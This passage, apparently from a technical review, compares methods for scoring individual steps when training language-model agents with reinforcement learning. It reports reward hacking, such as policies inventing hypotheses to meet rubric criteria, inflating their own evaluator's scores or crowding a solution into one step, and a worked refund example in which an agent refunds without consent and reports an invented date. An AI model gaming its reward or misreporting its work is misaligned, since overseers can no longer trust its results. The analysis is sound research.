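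### Adding scores or taking the lowest

Rubric scores that judge each step on its own, like those for the refund desk, don't measure progress, so subtracting one from the next makes no sense. Developers usually credit each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue for using the lowest of those scores instead. The table applies both rules to the refund example, without discounting.

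| Step | Rubric score | Sum from here on | Lowest from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the newer order | 1.00 | 3.25 | 0.50 |
| 2. Opens the older order | 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.50 |
| 3. Refunds without asking | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 4. Reports, with an invented date | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the agent began with two more harmless lookups, each scoring 1.00, the sum would rise from 3.25 to 5.25, but the lowest score would still be 0.50. Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a model on the sum in mathematics. Steps in which the model only thought about the problem scored well, so training made them more likely, until the model wrote nothing else and stopped solving problems. In the same example, training on the lowest score made every step less likely, and reduced the probability of the first incorrect step the most.

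The minimum has its own weaknesses, which matter more for agents. Steps 1 and 2 get 0.50 even though nothing was wrong with them. Like the weakest-link assumption, the rule does not account for agents recovering from a poor step. It is also sensitive to false alarms. If an evaluator wrongly gives a low score to 5 percent of good steps, 64 percent of faultless 20-step attempts will contain at least one low score, so the agent could learn to prefer short attempts for no good reason.

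### Three systems for training agents

The three systems below use step scores differently. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Principle Process Reward, which trains agents that search for answers. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that talk to users and call tools. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that look up evidence for medical questions. None of them describes updating the evaluator while the policy trains, so the evaluator is effectively frozen in all three.

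| System | Evaluator | What the policy trains on | Measured apart from task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle Process Reward | Trained, 8 billion parameters | Step score plus outcome, minus 1 | Evaluator's accuracy on steps |
| CM2 | Prompted, 30 billion parameters | Share of checklist items completed in the attempt | Only the judge's own reward |
| FaithMed | Prompted, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Outcome advantage plus 0.05 times step advantage | Scores on the training rubric |

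### Rescaling step scores against the outcome

Xu and colleagues train agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. As in ARCO, the outcome reward $R$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. To build the evaluator, they had GPT-4o and a large Qwen model score the steps of about 2,000 trajectories, discarded cases where the two scores differed by more than 0.4, and had people review the rest. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the reviewed data. The evaluator reads a short list of principles, such as extracting information correctly and writing a suitable query. It then writes an analysis and returns the points earned and the points available. The step score $\hat{s}_t$ is the points earned divided by the points available.

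The evaluator reads the search results along with the query, so a step's score depends partly on what the search engine happens to return. In one example, an agent searched for the classification of two plants, *Echium* and *Oxydendrum*. The query was sensible, but the search engine returned pages about other plants, and the step got 2 points out of 6. When the agent repeated the query, that step got 0 points.

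Each step before the final answer then earns

$$r_t = \hat{s}_t + R - 1.$$

A step's reward lies between 0 and 1 in a successful attempt, and between −1 and 0 in a failed one. Xu and colleagues designed the rule so that the agent can't earn a positive reward for high step scores in an attempt that fails. But it also prevents bad steps in a successful attempt from earning a negative reward. In another of their examples, the agent had to say whether King Diamond or Bob Marley came from Europe. It searched for the literal word "query", found a page about Quaker spiritual exercises, and answered correctly anyway. The evaluator rightly gave the search 1 point out of 6, but the rule turns this into a reward of +0.17, which is more than the 0 a perfect search earns in a failed attempt.

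A solution's final answer and its steps may often differ in correctness. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model judge every step in about 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The model judged 18.2 percent of the steps wrong in solutions with a correct answer, and 49.9 percent of the steps right in solutions with a wrong answer.

The step rewards also add up over an attempt, so a longer success earns more than a shorter one with equally good steps. The agent in these experiments could take only two or three turns, which left little room to exploit this, but an agent allowed 30 turns would have much more.

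The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over seven question sets. The outcome-only figure for each policy comes from the best of several existing methods that Xu and colleagues reran.

| Source of reward | 3-billion-parameter policy | 7-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 32.7 | 38.1 |
| Outcome and untrained Qwen3-8B | 32.9 | 34.9 |
| Outcome and untrained Qwen3-235B | 33.9 | 34.0 |
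| Outcome and trained evaluator | 37.5 | 40.0 |

The smaller policy scored 4.8 points higher with the trained evaluator than with outcome rewards alone, and the larger policy scored 1.9 points higher. With an untrained evaluator, the larger policy did worse than with outcome rewards alone. Part of the trained evaluator's advantage is that it almost always returned a usable score, while the untrained models did so only 70 to 90 percent of the time. Unusable replies lead to low rewards regardless of how good the step was.

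Xu and colleagues also changed one part of the system at a time and tested the smaller policy on three of the question sets. The full system averaged 49.1 percent, compared with 42.9 for the best outcome-only method in the table above. Adding all the step scores to the final reward gave 44.6, using the raw scores without rescaling gave 38.4, and removing the principles gave 35.5. The formula that combines the rewards therefore matters a great deal, since the same evaluator without rescaling did worse than the best outcome-only method. The drop without principles suggests that the written criteria helped, but the evaluator was trained on prompts with principles and may just score steps less accurately without them.

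### Turning checklist items into advantages

CM2 uses no outcome reward. Zhang, Song and colleagues started from synthetic dialogues between users, agents and tools, and had GPT-5 write a checklist for each user message based on how the agent in the dialogue handled it. Each item is a yes-or-no question with a pass condition and a weight, and some items depend on others. In the refund example, "Does the agent ask the customer to confirm the refund?" might depend on "Has the agent retrieved the order with the bottle?" A language model simulates the more than 5,000 tools. After each step, a prompted judge decides which items the agent has satisfied.

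The simulated customer repeats the user's messages from the original dialogue, regardless of what the agent has just written. If the agent asks for confirmation and the original agent never did, the customer won't answer.

In the version that gives credit to individual steps, an item is open at a step if the agent has satisfied everything it depends on but not yet the item itself. Let $\tilde{r}$ be 1 at every open step if the agent goes on to satisfy the item, and 0 if it never does. Zhang, Song and colleagues call this backfilling, because steps that prepared for the success share the credit. Let $b$ be the share of attempts in the group that satisfy the item. The advantage of an open step is then

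$$A = \tilde{r} - b.$$

They omit the usual division by the standard deviation to keep training stable. Suppose three of four attempts ask the customer to confirm, so $b = 0.75$. The table starts after the agent has retrieved the order.

| Attempt | Steps while the item is open | $\tilde{r}$ | Advantage of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks | 1 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Rereads the order, then asks | 1 | +0.25 |
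| 3 | Asks | 1 | +0.25 |
| 4 | Refunds, then reports | 0 | −0.75 |

If several items are open at once, the step gets the weighted average of their advantages. Training on this item strongly discourages the unauthorised refund. But in attempt 2, rereading the order contributed nothing and still gets the same credit as asking, because backfilling can't distinguish a step that prepared for a success from one that merely came before it.

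Zhang, Song and colleagues compared this version with one that gives a single advantage to each turn of the conversation and one that gives a single advantage to the whole attempt. Credit for individual steps produced the fastest early progress, but finer credit also led to an earlier and more severe collapse. They attribute this to the judge's errors entering training more often when every step has its own reward. Backfilling may also have contributed, but they used it only in the step-level version, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

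The final system therefore gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, based on the weighted share of checklist items the agent satisfied. In a one-turn dialogue where the confirmation item has a weight of 0.4, that item would add 0.10 to the advantage of every step in the three attempts that asked and subtract 0.30 from that of every step in the one that didn't. Each item counts once, when the agent first satisfies it, so the agent gains nothing by delaying. CM2's results are therefore evidence for detailed checklists, but not for giving individual steps their own rewards.

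The table compares CM2 with the 8-billion-parameter model it started from, the same model after more imitation of the training dialogues, and the judge acting as an agent. All figures are the benchmarks' own scores.

| Benchmark | Starting model | More imitation | CM2 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 18.6 | 18.4 | 26.8 | 32.0 |
| BFCL, conversations | 19.4 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 34.3 |
| BFCL, web search | 14.0 | 13.5 | 27.5 | 20.5 |
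| ToolSandbox | 56.2 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 65.2 |

These gains are large and consistent. On three of the four tests, the policy also outperformed the model that judged it, which suggests that a model can use a checklist to grade work it couldn't do as well itself. But some of the knowledge used in grading came from GPT-5, which wrote the checklists from finished dialogues.

Zhang, Song and colleagues didn't compare CM2 with reinforcement learning on another reward or check the judge's verdicts against human labels. Their experiment shows that practising with checklist rewards beats imitating the dialogues, but not how much of the gain depends on those verdicts being right. The collapse of the more detailed versions also appeared in the judge's reward, so that result depends on the same unchecked verdicts.

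### Different criteria for different steps

FaithMed's rubric follows the five stages of evidence-based medicine. The agent should ask a clear clinical question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient, and assess its own conclusion. Zhang, Sun and colleagues use a fixed rule to decide which stages apply to a step. The judge checks the opening step for a clear question and every search for how well it acquires evidence. Once the agent has retrieved documents, the judge also checks how the agent appraises and applies them. In the final answer, the judge checks whether the agent assesses its own conclusion. The judge therefore never marks down a search for lacking a conclusion. It reads the evidence the agent had before the step but not the step's results, so a sensible query doesn't lose points because the search engine failed.

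The researchers worked with clinicians to write 26 yes-or-no criteria and tested them on 300 trajectories. They merged criteria whose verdicts correlated above 0.70, rewrote those that rarely applied, and removed those that the agent met more than 95 percent or less than 5 percent of the time. After three rounds, 15 criteria remained, which a medical expert then edited.

During training, the agent attempts each question eight times. The method compares each step's rubric score with the scores of other steps that followed similar evidence, which gives a step advantage $A^P$. It then adds this to the usual outcome advantage $A^O$:

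$$A = A^O + 0.05\,A^P.$$

If half of the attempts succeed, the outcome advantage is +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures. A step in a failed attempt still gets −0.90 even if it scores two standard deviations above its comparison group's mean. The step score therefore has little influence when outcomes differ, but it is the only signal when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. The table gives average accuracy over seven medical benchmarks, with and without a preliminary stage in which the policy imitated successful attempts by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

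| Reward | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B after imitation | 4B after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6 | 52.5 | 41.0 | 54.2 |
| Outcome only | 41.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 57.4 |
| Outcome and rubric score for the whole attempt | 41.5 | 56.8 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Outcome and rubric score for each step | 47.8 | 61.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 |

Without imitation, adding step scores improved results by 6.8 and 4.7 points over outcome-only training, or 5.8 on average. (The paper's introduction gives 10.8, which its results don't support.) After imitation, step scores added only 1.1 and 2.1 points. For the larger policy without imitation, over half of the gain came from a single benchmark of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0 to 56.5 percent. Imitation alone reached 57.8 percent on that benchmark. Some of the gain from step scores may therefore have come from basic working habits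 that a policy can learn equally well from demonstrations.

Comparing the last two rows is more informative about the step scores. Scoring the whole attempt gives an opening search credit or blame for how the agent later appraised the evidence. Giving each step only its own scores worked better in all four columns. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also compared similar steps while still scoring the whole attempt, which helped only a little. So it matters which step receives which score. That could be because the judge's verdicts are accurate, or because the fixed rule sends each criterion to a step that can satisfy it.

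This seems to contradict CM2's finding that credit for individual steps leads to collapse. But FaithMed keeps the outcome reward as its main signal and doesn't backfill credit. Its attempts may also be much shorter, since the DeepSeek-R1 demonstrations averaged 1.8 steps, while CM2's dialogues could run to 30 turns.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also measured how well the policies met the rubric. The larger policy's score for acquiring evidence rose from 30.2 to 53.9, and its score for self-assessment rose from 9.0 to 19.1. When they trained the smaller policy without one of the five stages, that stage's score dropped by 3 to 9 points. The rewards therefore changed the behaviour they targeted, at least as the rubric defines it.

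Some of the criteria, however, reward particular phrases. One requires the agent to name a tempting first hypothesis and then reject it, so an agent that reasons correctly from the start fails that criterion. Another requires the agent to mention at least one trade-off. An agent can learn to invent a wrong hypothesis and reject it, or to add a sentence about a trade-off, without reasoning any better. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims.

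### Why a better agent does not validate the scores

An inaccurate evaluator can train a good policy, because training averages over many scores. Suppose an agent should ask for confirmation before issuing a refund, and the evaluator approves of asking 60 percent of the time and of refunding at once 40 percent of the time. Four in ten of its verdicts are wrong, but asking scores higher on average over thousands of attempts, so the agent learns to ask. If the evaluator had to choose between the two actions for a single customer, breaking ties at random, it would be right only 60 percent of the time. Success in training is therefore poor evidence that a shop could trust the evaluator to approve individual refunds.

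The results of Xu and colleagues are consistent with this. They tested their evaluator on a roughly balanced set of 2,000 trajectories, labelled by models and reviewed by people. It judged 61.3 percent of steps correctly, compared with 59.0 percent for the untrained Qwen3-8B, a difference of less than two standard errors. Yet the policies it trained were about 5 points better than those trained with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-235B judged only 11.6 percent of steps correctly, mostly because it tried to answer the question instead of evaluating the step, but it trained policies about as well as Qwen3-8B did. Its replies were usable much more often during training than in the test, so its results in the two settings aren't fully comparable. Even so, an evaluator's accuracy on steps was a poor guide to how good a policy it would train. Similarly, ARCO's search scores predicted success only slightly better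 than chance, yet its policies did at least as well as those trained on outcomes.

The step scores may also help for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. In Principle Process Reward and FaithMed, the policy still trains on outcomes, which could account for much of what it learns. Extra rewards can make training more stable or lead the agent to try more varied actions. Xu and colleagues report that their outcome-only run collapsed within 300 training steps on one question set, so a reward that only prevented the collapse would have looked like better credit assignment.

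An evaluator's consistent errors don't average out. If it always gives extra credit to messages that quote the store policy, the agent will learn to quote the policy. Task success might not reveal this for a long time, and it can't reveal errors about criteria that don't affect success, such as asking for confirmation. In one of Choudhury's runs, success started to fall only late in training, while the process reward kept rising.

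### Controls that would separate the explanations

A developer can find out what the scores contribute by damaging them deliberately and training again.

| Control | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Give every step the same score | The reward formula | Whether the evaluator contributes anything |
| Give each step a random score | The range and spread of the scores | Whether added noise alone helps |
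| Shuffle scores between similar steps in different attempts | The exact set of scores | Whether the scores reflect the quality of the steps |
| Shuffle scores within each attempt | The attempt's total | Whether it matters which step gets which score |

None of the three papers reports a run with constant, random or shuffled scores. For Principle Process Reward, fixing every step score at 0.5 would remove the evaluator but keep the rescaling. If the policy still beat outcome-only training, the gain would come from the way the formula spreads the outcome over the steps. In FaithMed, shuffling the scores within each group of comparable steps would show whether the judge's verdicts matter or only the extra variation they introduce. In CM2's final version, the reward is a total, so shuffling scores within an attempt would change nothing. The developer would have to shuffle the totals among attempts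 at the same task.

Each control needs several training runs. If runs with the same settings typically differ by 2 points, a 1-point drop in a single shuffled run could be due to chance.

Xie and colleagues ran some of the other checks that these systems lack, although their policies solve mathematics and coding problems instead of acting as agents. Their judge decides which criteria a solution meets and which step each criterion concerns. They used the same rubrics and judge to compare this method with that of Gunjal and colleagues, which gives the whole solution one rubric reward. An 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 72.5 percent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with step rewards and 69.0 percent without them. As in FaithMed, the verdicts come from the same source, so the difference must come from how the method uses them.

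Two of the researchers also checked the judge directly by marking 664 criteria by hand in 100 solutions. They agreed with the judge on 89.3 percent of the verdicts. When they and the judge both named a step, they chose the same one 80.7 percent of the time. The solutions came from different points in training, which is important because a policy's steps change as it learns, and a judge that evaluated the early ones well may misjudge the later ones.

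Replacing the judge with a much smaller model lowered the policy's accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 71.0 percent. This makes the method more practical, but it also suggests that the policy's accuracy depends little on the judge's quality. Xie and colleagues therefore had a separate judge assess the trained policies' steps on 30 competition problems. It rated 85.2 percent of steps correct after training with step rewards and 80.8 percent after training with whole-solution rewards, though the difference is uncertain with so few problems.

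One altered version of their method shows that a reward formula can undermine training even when the verdicts are good. Normally, their method compares each step's score with scores for the same step in other attempts, so a criterion that every attempt meets adds no reward. When they removed this comparison, such criteria added reward every time. The policy began to put its entire solution into a single step, which then received all the reward, and its average accuracy fell to 56.8 percent.

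## Comparisons with methods that train no step evaluator

Training a step evaluator is worthwhile only if it assigns credit to steps better than methods that need fewer resources. Several methods from 2026 score each step with an off-the-shelf model, apply checks written in code, divide a verdict on the whole attempt among its steps, or rerun the task from a chosen point. This section also covers two methods that keep a trained evaluator but limit its role in training.

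### One yes-or-no question per step

A decision model answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities and writes no text. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use one called Jev 1.13 to score steps, a method they call DM-PRM. After each attempt, they give Jev the task and a log of the actions and results, and ask whether each step made progress. They don't train Jev themselves, and because it is closed, they don't know what data its developer used.

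The question includes some guidance. For the household game ALFWorld, opening an unsearched place that could hold a needed object counts as progress, and repeating an earlier step doesn't. It is in effect a short rubric for the whole benchmark. If $p_k$ is the probability of "yes" for step $k$, the step's credit is

$$c_k = \frac{p_k - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group's attempts. Training adds a multiple of this credit to the usual advantage. The credit still separates steps when every attempt fails, as happened in 9 of 16 groups in the first round of ALFWorld training and 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shop.

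On WebShop, this formula taught the agent to browse more and buy less, even though the scores themselves were reasonable. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average and searches 0.46. Fan, Zheng and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the policy, adding DM-PRM to GRPO raised success from 66.3 to 90.0 percent on ALFWorld and from 59.1 to 72.2 percent on WebShop. In ALFWorld rooms the agent had never seen, success rose from 63.7 to 92.9 percent. Success rose in all three ALFWorld training runs, so the improvement over GRPO is well established. The WebShop figures are weaker evidence because 91 percent of the test goals also occur in training, but DM-PRM also beat GRPO on a separate set of unseen goals.

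However, most of the ALFWorld gain is possible without a model to judge the steps. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares the results of different actions taken from the same state, reached 86.3 percent. GraphGPO, which links the visited states into a graph, reached 88.6 percent. Adding DM-PRM raised these figures to 91.3 and 94.0 percent. DM-PRM therefore adds about 5 points to methods that already assign credit to steps, compared with 24 points to one that doesn't.

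The log given to the decision model ends with a line showing whether the attempt succeeded, so the model's scores could simply repeat the outcome. Fan, Zheng and colleagues found that on ALFWorld the kind of action explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did. Actions with no effect scored the same in successful and failed attempts.

### Checks written as code

In *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes 15 yes-or-no checks for each benchmark before training. Five concern useful information that a step reveals, five concern progress on the task, and five concern invalid or useless actions. Fixed code fills in the details of each task, such as the object to move and its destination. It then applies the checks to the state before the action, the action and the result, so no model judges anything during training.

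The reward has two parts. The first adds points whenever a step passes an information or progress check, and subtracts points for invalid actions. An agent could collect these points repeatedly, so the second part rewards only changes in the checklist score, where each positive check counts once. The final mixture gives the second part a weight of 0.8. Using the second part alone lowered ALFWorld success from 92.0 to 88.3 percent.

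With the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy as DM-PRM, TRCA reached 92.0 percent on ALFWorld and 78.4 percent on WebShop. In the same experiments, GRPO scored 77.9 and 71.4 percent, and GraphGPO scored 91.7 and 75.5 percent. TRCA's ALFWorld results had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three runs, so its 0.3-point lead over GraphGPO there is too small to be meaningful. Its 2.9-point lead on WebShop is more convincing, and it had a similar lead there with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

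Fan, Zheng and colleagues also tried replacing their decision model with a coded rule, which gave 1 to any valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat, and 0 to everything else. After 60 rounds of training, the agent succeeded on 11.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 37.1 percent for GRPO and 72.1 percent for DM-PRM. It had learned to look around and examine things, which satisfied the rule but didn't advance the task. TRCA's results suggest that the problem was this particular rule. TRCA's checks give no points for an action that is merely valid, and most of its reward can be earned only once.

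Code can check only what the environment returns in a predictable form. On the refund desk, it could confirm that the shop delivered an item within the last 30 days, because the database contains the delivery date. It could not reliably determine whether the reply "fine, I suppose" is a clear yes.

### Dividing up a verdict on the whole attempt

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a method from Carnegie Mellon and IBM, trains agents without any outcome reward. GPT-5.4 writes criteria for each task, first from the instructions and then from each of six attempts. It marks every finished attempt as passing or failing each applicable criterion and cites the steps responsible. DRACO drops criteria that no attempt failed. An attempt's reward is its passes minus its failures, divided by their sum, and GRPO turns this into an advantage $A$.

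A formula then divides $A$ among the steps. Let $Q_j$ be the share of passes among the verdicts that cite step $j$. A step that no verdict cites gets the average $Q$ of the cited steps. The weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$ if $A$ is positive or zero, and $1 - Q_j$ if it is negative. With $n_j$ tokens in the step and $N$ in all steps, the step's advantage is

$$a_j = A \cdot \frac{N\,w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}.$$

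Suppose the refund agent passes "finds the order" at step 2 and "refunds the right amount" at step 3. It fails "gets agreement first" at step 3 and "promises only what it knows" at step 4. If the steps are equally long, the advantages are as follows.

| Step | $Q$ | Advantage if $A = -1$ | Advantage if $A = +1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the newer order | 0.50 | −1 | +1 |
| 2. Opens the older order | 1.00 | 0 | +2 |
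| 3. Refunds without asking | 0.50 | −1 | +1 |
| 4. Reports, with an invented date | 0.00 | −2 | 0 |

In a below-average attempt, the invented date receives twice the penalty of the unauthorised refund, because the refund also passed a criterion. In an above-average attempt, training reinforces the unauthorised refund, because a step's training signal cannot have the opposite sign to that of the whole attempt. Principle Process Reward had a similar weakness in successful attempts.

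Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. They tested it on two sets of AppWorld tasks and on the banking tasks of τ-bench, which weren't part of training. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training reward | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, hard | τ-bench banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| True outcome | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
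| Fixed rubric, whole attempt | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric, divided among steps | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| New criteria for each task, whole attempt | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| New criteria, divided among steps (DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |
| DRACO with the policy as its own judge | 81.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |

Even a fixed rubric applied to whole attempts did about as well as the true outcome, which is encouraging for tasks where no program can check success. The value of dividing the verdict is less certain. It added 3.2, 2.2 and 0.7 points with new criteria, but lowered two of the three scores with the fixed rubric. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues suggest that general criteria don't identify particular steps clearly enough. The 3.2-point gain is about five of the 168 tasks in the normal AppWorld set, and the paper doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

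The DRACO experiments also included a control that the systems in the previous section lacked, which was training on random rewards. It reached 74.0 percent on the normal AppWorld tasks, so most of DRACO's gain depends on the judge's verdicts. The control doesn't show whether the judge cited the right steps. Moving the judge's citations to random steps would test that. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a formula can credit the wrong steps and still improve a policy.

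The GPT-5.4 calls cost 1,607 dollars for 100 training updates. Using the policy as its own judge cut the cost to 316 dollars but made the judge more lenient. In a simpler version of this setup, the policy passed 30.4 percent of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, and failed only 1.3 percent of those GPT-5.4 had passed. Its pass rate on the criteria GPT-5.4 had failed rose from 22 percent in the first quarter of training to 35 percent in the last.

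SWE-TRACE, the coding system described earlier, trains a rubric evaluator but uses it to score whole trajectories, without dividing the score among steps. Han and colleagues say this is because the evaluator learned from comparisons of whole trajectories, with no manual labels for steps. Their abstract, confusingly, describes feedback on intermediate steps. Despite their stated reason, they also use the evaluator to choose actions.

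Their reward also ranks every attempt that passes the software tests above every attempt that fails. With a rubric score $s$ between 0 and 1 and a constant $\gamma$ above one half, a failing attempt earns $(1-\gamma)s$ and a passing one earns $\gamma + (1-\gamma)s$. If $\gamma$ is 0.7, failures earn at most 0.3 and passes at least 0.7. But when all attempts in a group pass or all fail, their rewards differ only because of their rubric scores, and GRPO magnifies even small differences. In a group of two passing attempts, rubric scores of 0.80 and 0.82 would give advantages of −1 and +1.

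Training with the rubric raised success from 36.2 to 38.9 percent for the 4-billion-parameter policy and from 61.1 to 63.5 percent for the 30-billion-parameter one, compared with training on test results alone. Each gain amounts to only 12 to 14 of 500 issues. Both policies also used about 10 percent fewer tokens per issue.

### Checking a judge's choice by rerunning the task

A judge can also pick out which steps to examine without deciding how much credit they get. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProVer, which does this in groups where some attempts succeed but fewer than half. GPT-5.4 mini compares one success with the failures and picks a segment of up to four steps that may have made the difference. The system then restores the states just before and just after the segment and runs the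 policy to the end eight times from each. If the success rate is higher from the later state, the steps in the segment receive the difference as a bonus.

For example, if two of eight runs started before the segment succeed, and six of eight started after it succeed, the segment's steps get a bonus of 0.50. The table gives average scores over ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
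|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra runs as ProVer | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| Judge's step labels used directly (CriticSearch) | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| Random segment, checked by rerunning | not reported | 59.7 |
| Judge's segment, checked by rerunning (ProVer) | 59.4 | 64.4 |

In the controls, the extra runs didn't help by themselves, and neither did rerunning from random segments, so the judge's choice of segment matters. Using the same underlying model's verdicts directly as credit also worked less well than checking them. The paper reports variation between evaluations of each policy but not between training runs, so the method's 2.1-point lead over CriticSearch with the larger policy is uncertain.

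Eight runs from each point give a very noisy estimate. If the policy succeeds 25 percent of the time both before and after a segment, the segment still gets a bonus about 39 percent of the time. Because ProVer ignores negative differences, these errors don't average out. Still, the judge seems to find segments that matter. On the search questions, 62.5 percent of its choices earned a bonus, compared with 19.5 percent of random segments. Replacing GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, lowered the average score from 64.4 to 62.4.

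ProVer needs an environment it can restore, so it cannot be used on a live shop. Its credit also measures only success, so with enough runs the unauthorised refund would receive a bonus of about 0.08, the amount by which it raised the chance of success in the earlier example.

### Step scores only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses an existing trained step evaluator for mathematics, but only on problems where every attempt gets the final answer wrong. If some attempts are right and some wrong, training uses only the final answers. Hard problems often require the evaluator. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 45.6 percent of problems in one training set and 82.9 percent in another.

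When the evaluator is used, the method adds each step's score to all later scores and compares the total with the totals for all steps in the group. The table gives the policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Always use step scores | Only when every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7 | 27.8 |

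GRPO using only final answers scored 24.8. Limiting when the evaluator could act therefore mattered far more than giving each step its own credit. VeriGate's 3-point gain is a relative gain of 12 percent. The paper reports about 20 percent because it averages the relative gains on each benchmark, and one set of competition problems dominates that average.

The unrestricted version also shows that when step scores replace the outcome, a policy can learn mainly to raise its own evaluator's scores. The policy trained on multiplied step scores earned an average score of 0.51 from its own evaluator but only 0.03 from a second one. The VeriGate policy earned 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems in this test.

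Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every step's sum leaves training unchanged, and present this as protection against reward hacking. The proof doesn't cover a policy that finds a phrase adding 0.1 to every step's score, because the sums then rise by different amounts. In a ten-step solution, the first step's sum rises by 1.0 and the last step's by only 0.1. Longer solutions also collect larger sums, the weakness of summed scores described earlier. VeriGate's experiments cover only mathematics. Under its rule, the evaluator on the refund desk would never judge an unauthorised refund in a successful attempt.

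### Which results can be compared

| Method | Who judges | When | What grounds the credit | Reported cost of judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM-PRM | General decision model | After the attempt | Model's answers, informed by the outcome | About $19 per ALFWorld run |
| TRCA | Code applying 15 prewritten checks | After each step's result | Environment's response, plus the outcome | No model calls during training |
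| DRACO | GPT-5.4 or the policy | After the attempt | Judge's verdicts only | $1,607 or $316 per 100 updates |
| SWE-TRACE | Trained rubric evaluator | After the attempt | Software tests, then the rubric score | Not given |
| ProVer | GPT-5.4 mini chooses a segment | After a group of attempts | Success rates in new runs, plus the outcome | $4–11 per 100 updates, and 2–17% more policy tokens |
| VeriGate | Existing trained step evaluator | When every attempt fails | Final answers, or step scores if all are wrong | Not given |

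The costs cover different numbers of attempts. DM-PRM's 19 dollars pays for judging 19,200 attempts, or about a tenth of a cent each. DRACO with GPT-5.4 costs about 17 cents per attempt, though part of that pays for writing criteria.

Only DM-PRM and TRCA use the same tasks and the same policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their results still can't be ranked against each other because the same baselines scored differently in the two papers.

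| Method | ALFWorld, DM-PRM paper | ALFWorld, TRCA paper | WebShop, DM-PRM paper | WebShop, TRCA paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 71.4 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.7 | 66.1 | 65.0 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 91.7 | 73.8 | 75.5 |
| DM-PRM added to GRPO | 90.0 | | 72.2 | |
| DM-PRM added to GiGPO | 91.3 | | 69.6 | |
| DM-PRM added to GraphGPO | 94.0 | | 75.9 | |
| TRCA | | 92.0 | | 78.4 |

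DM-PRM improves more over GRPO than TRCA does on both ALFWorld and WebShop. TRCA improves more over GiGPO, whose way of grouping similar states it borrows, than DM-PRM does, slightly on ALFWorld and by much more on WebShop. A fair comparison would run DM-PRM and TRCA in the same code, with the same test episodes.

ProVer also uses ALFWorld and WebShop, but with newer policies of 2 and 4 billion parameters. Its GRPO baselines score 42.5 and 45.7 percent on WebShop, well below those of the smaller policy in the other two papers, so the set-ups clearly differ. DRACO is tested on app tasks, SWE-TRACE on software issues and VeriGate on mathematics problems, so these three share no tasks.

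None of the five agent papers compares its method with one that uses an evaluator trained on labelled steps, so none shows what training the evaluator adds. The comparison would be easy to run with DM-PRM because its formula needs only one number per step. Researchers could replace the decision model's probabilities with a trained evaluator's scores and leave everything else unchanged.

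## Training against evaluators whose errors are known exactly

When training on step scores goes badly, it is usually hard to tell how much of the problem came from errors in the scores, because nobody knows the correct scores. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where a program can compute the correct score. They trained a model on deliberately flawed versions of that score and recorded the correct one for every output. The task is much simpler than an agent's work, since the model only explains a single decision.

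### Explanations that a program can grade

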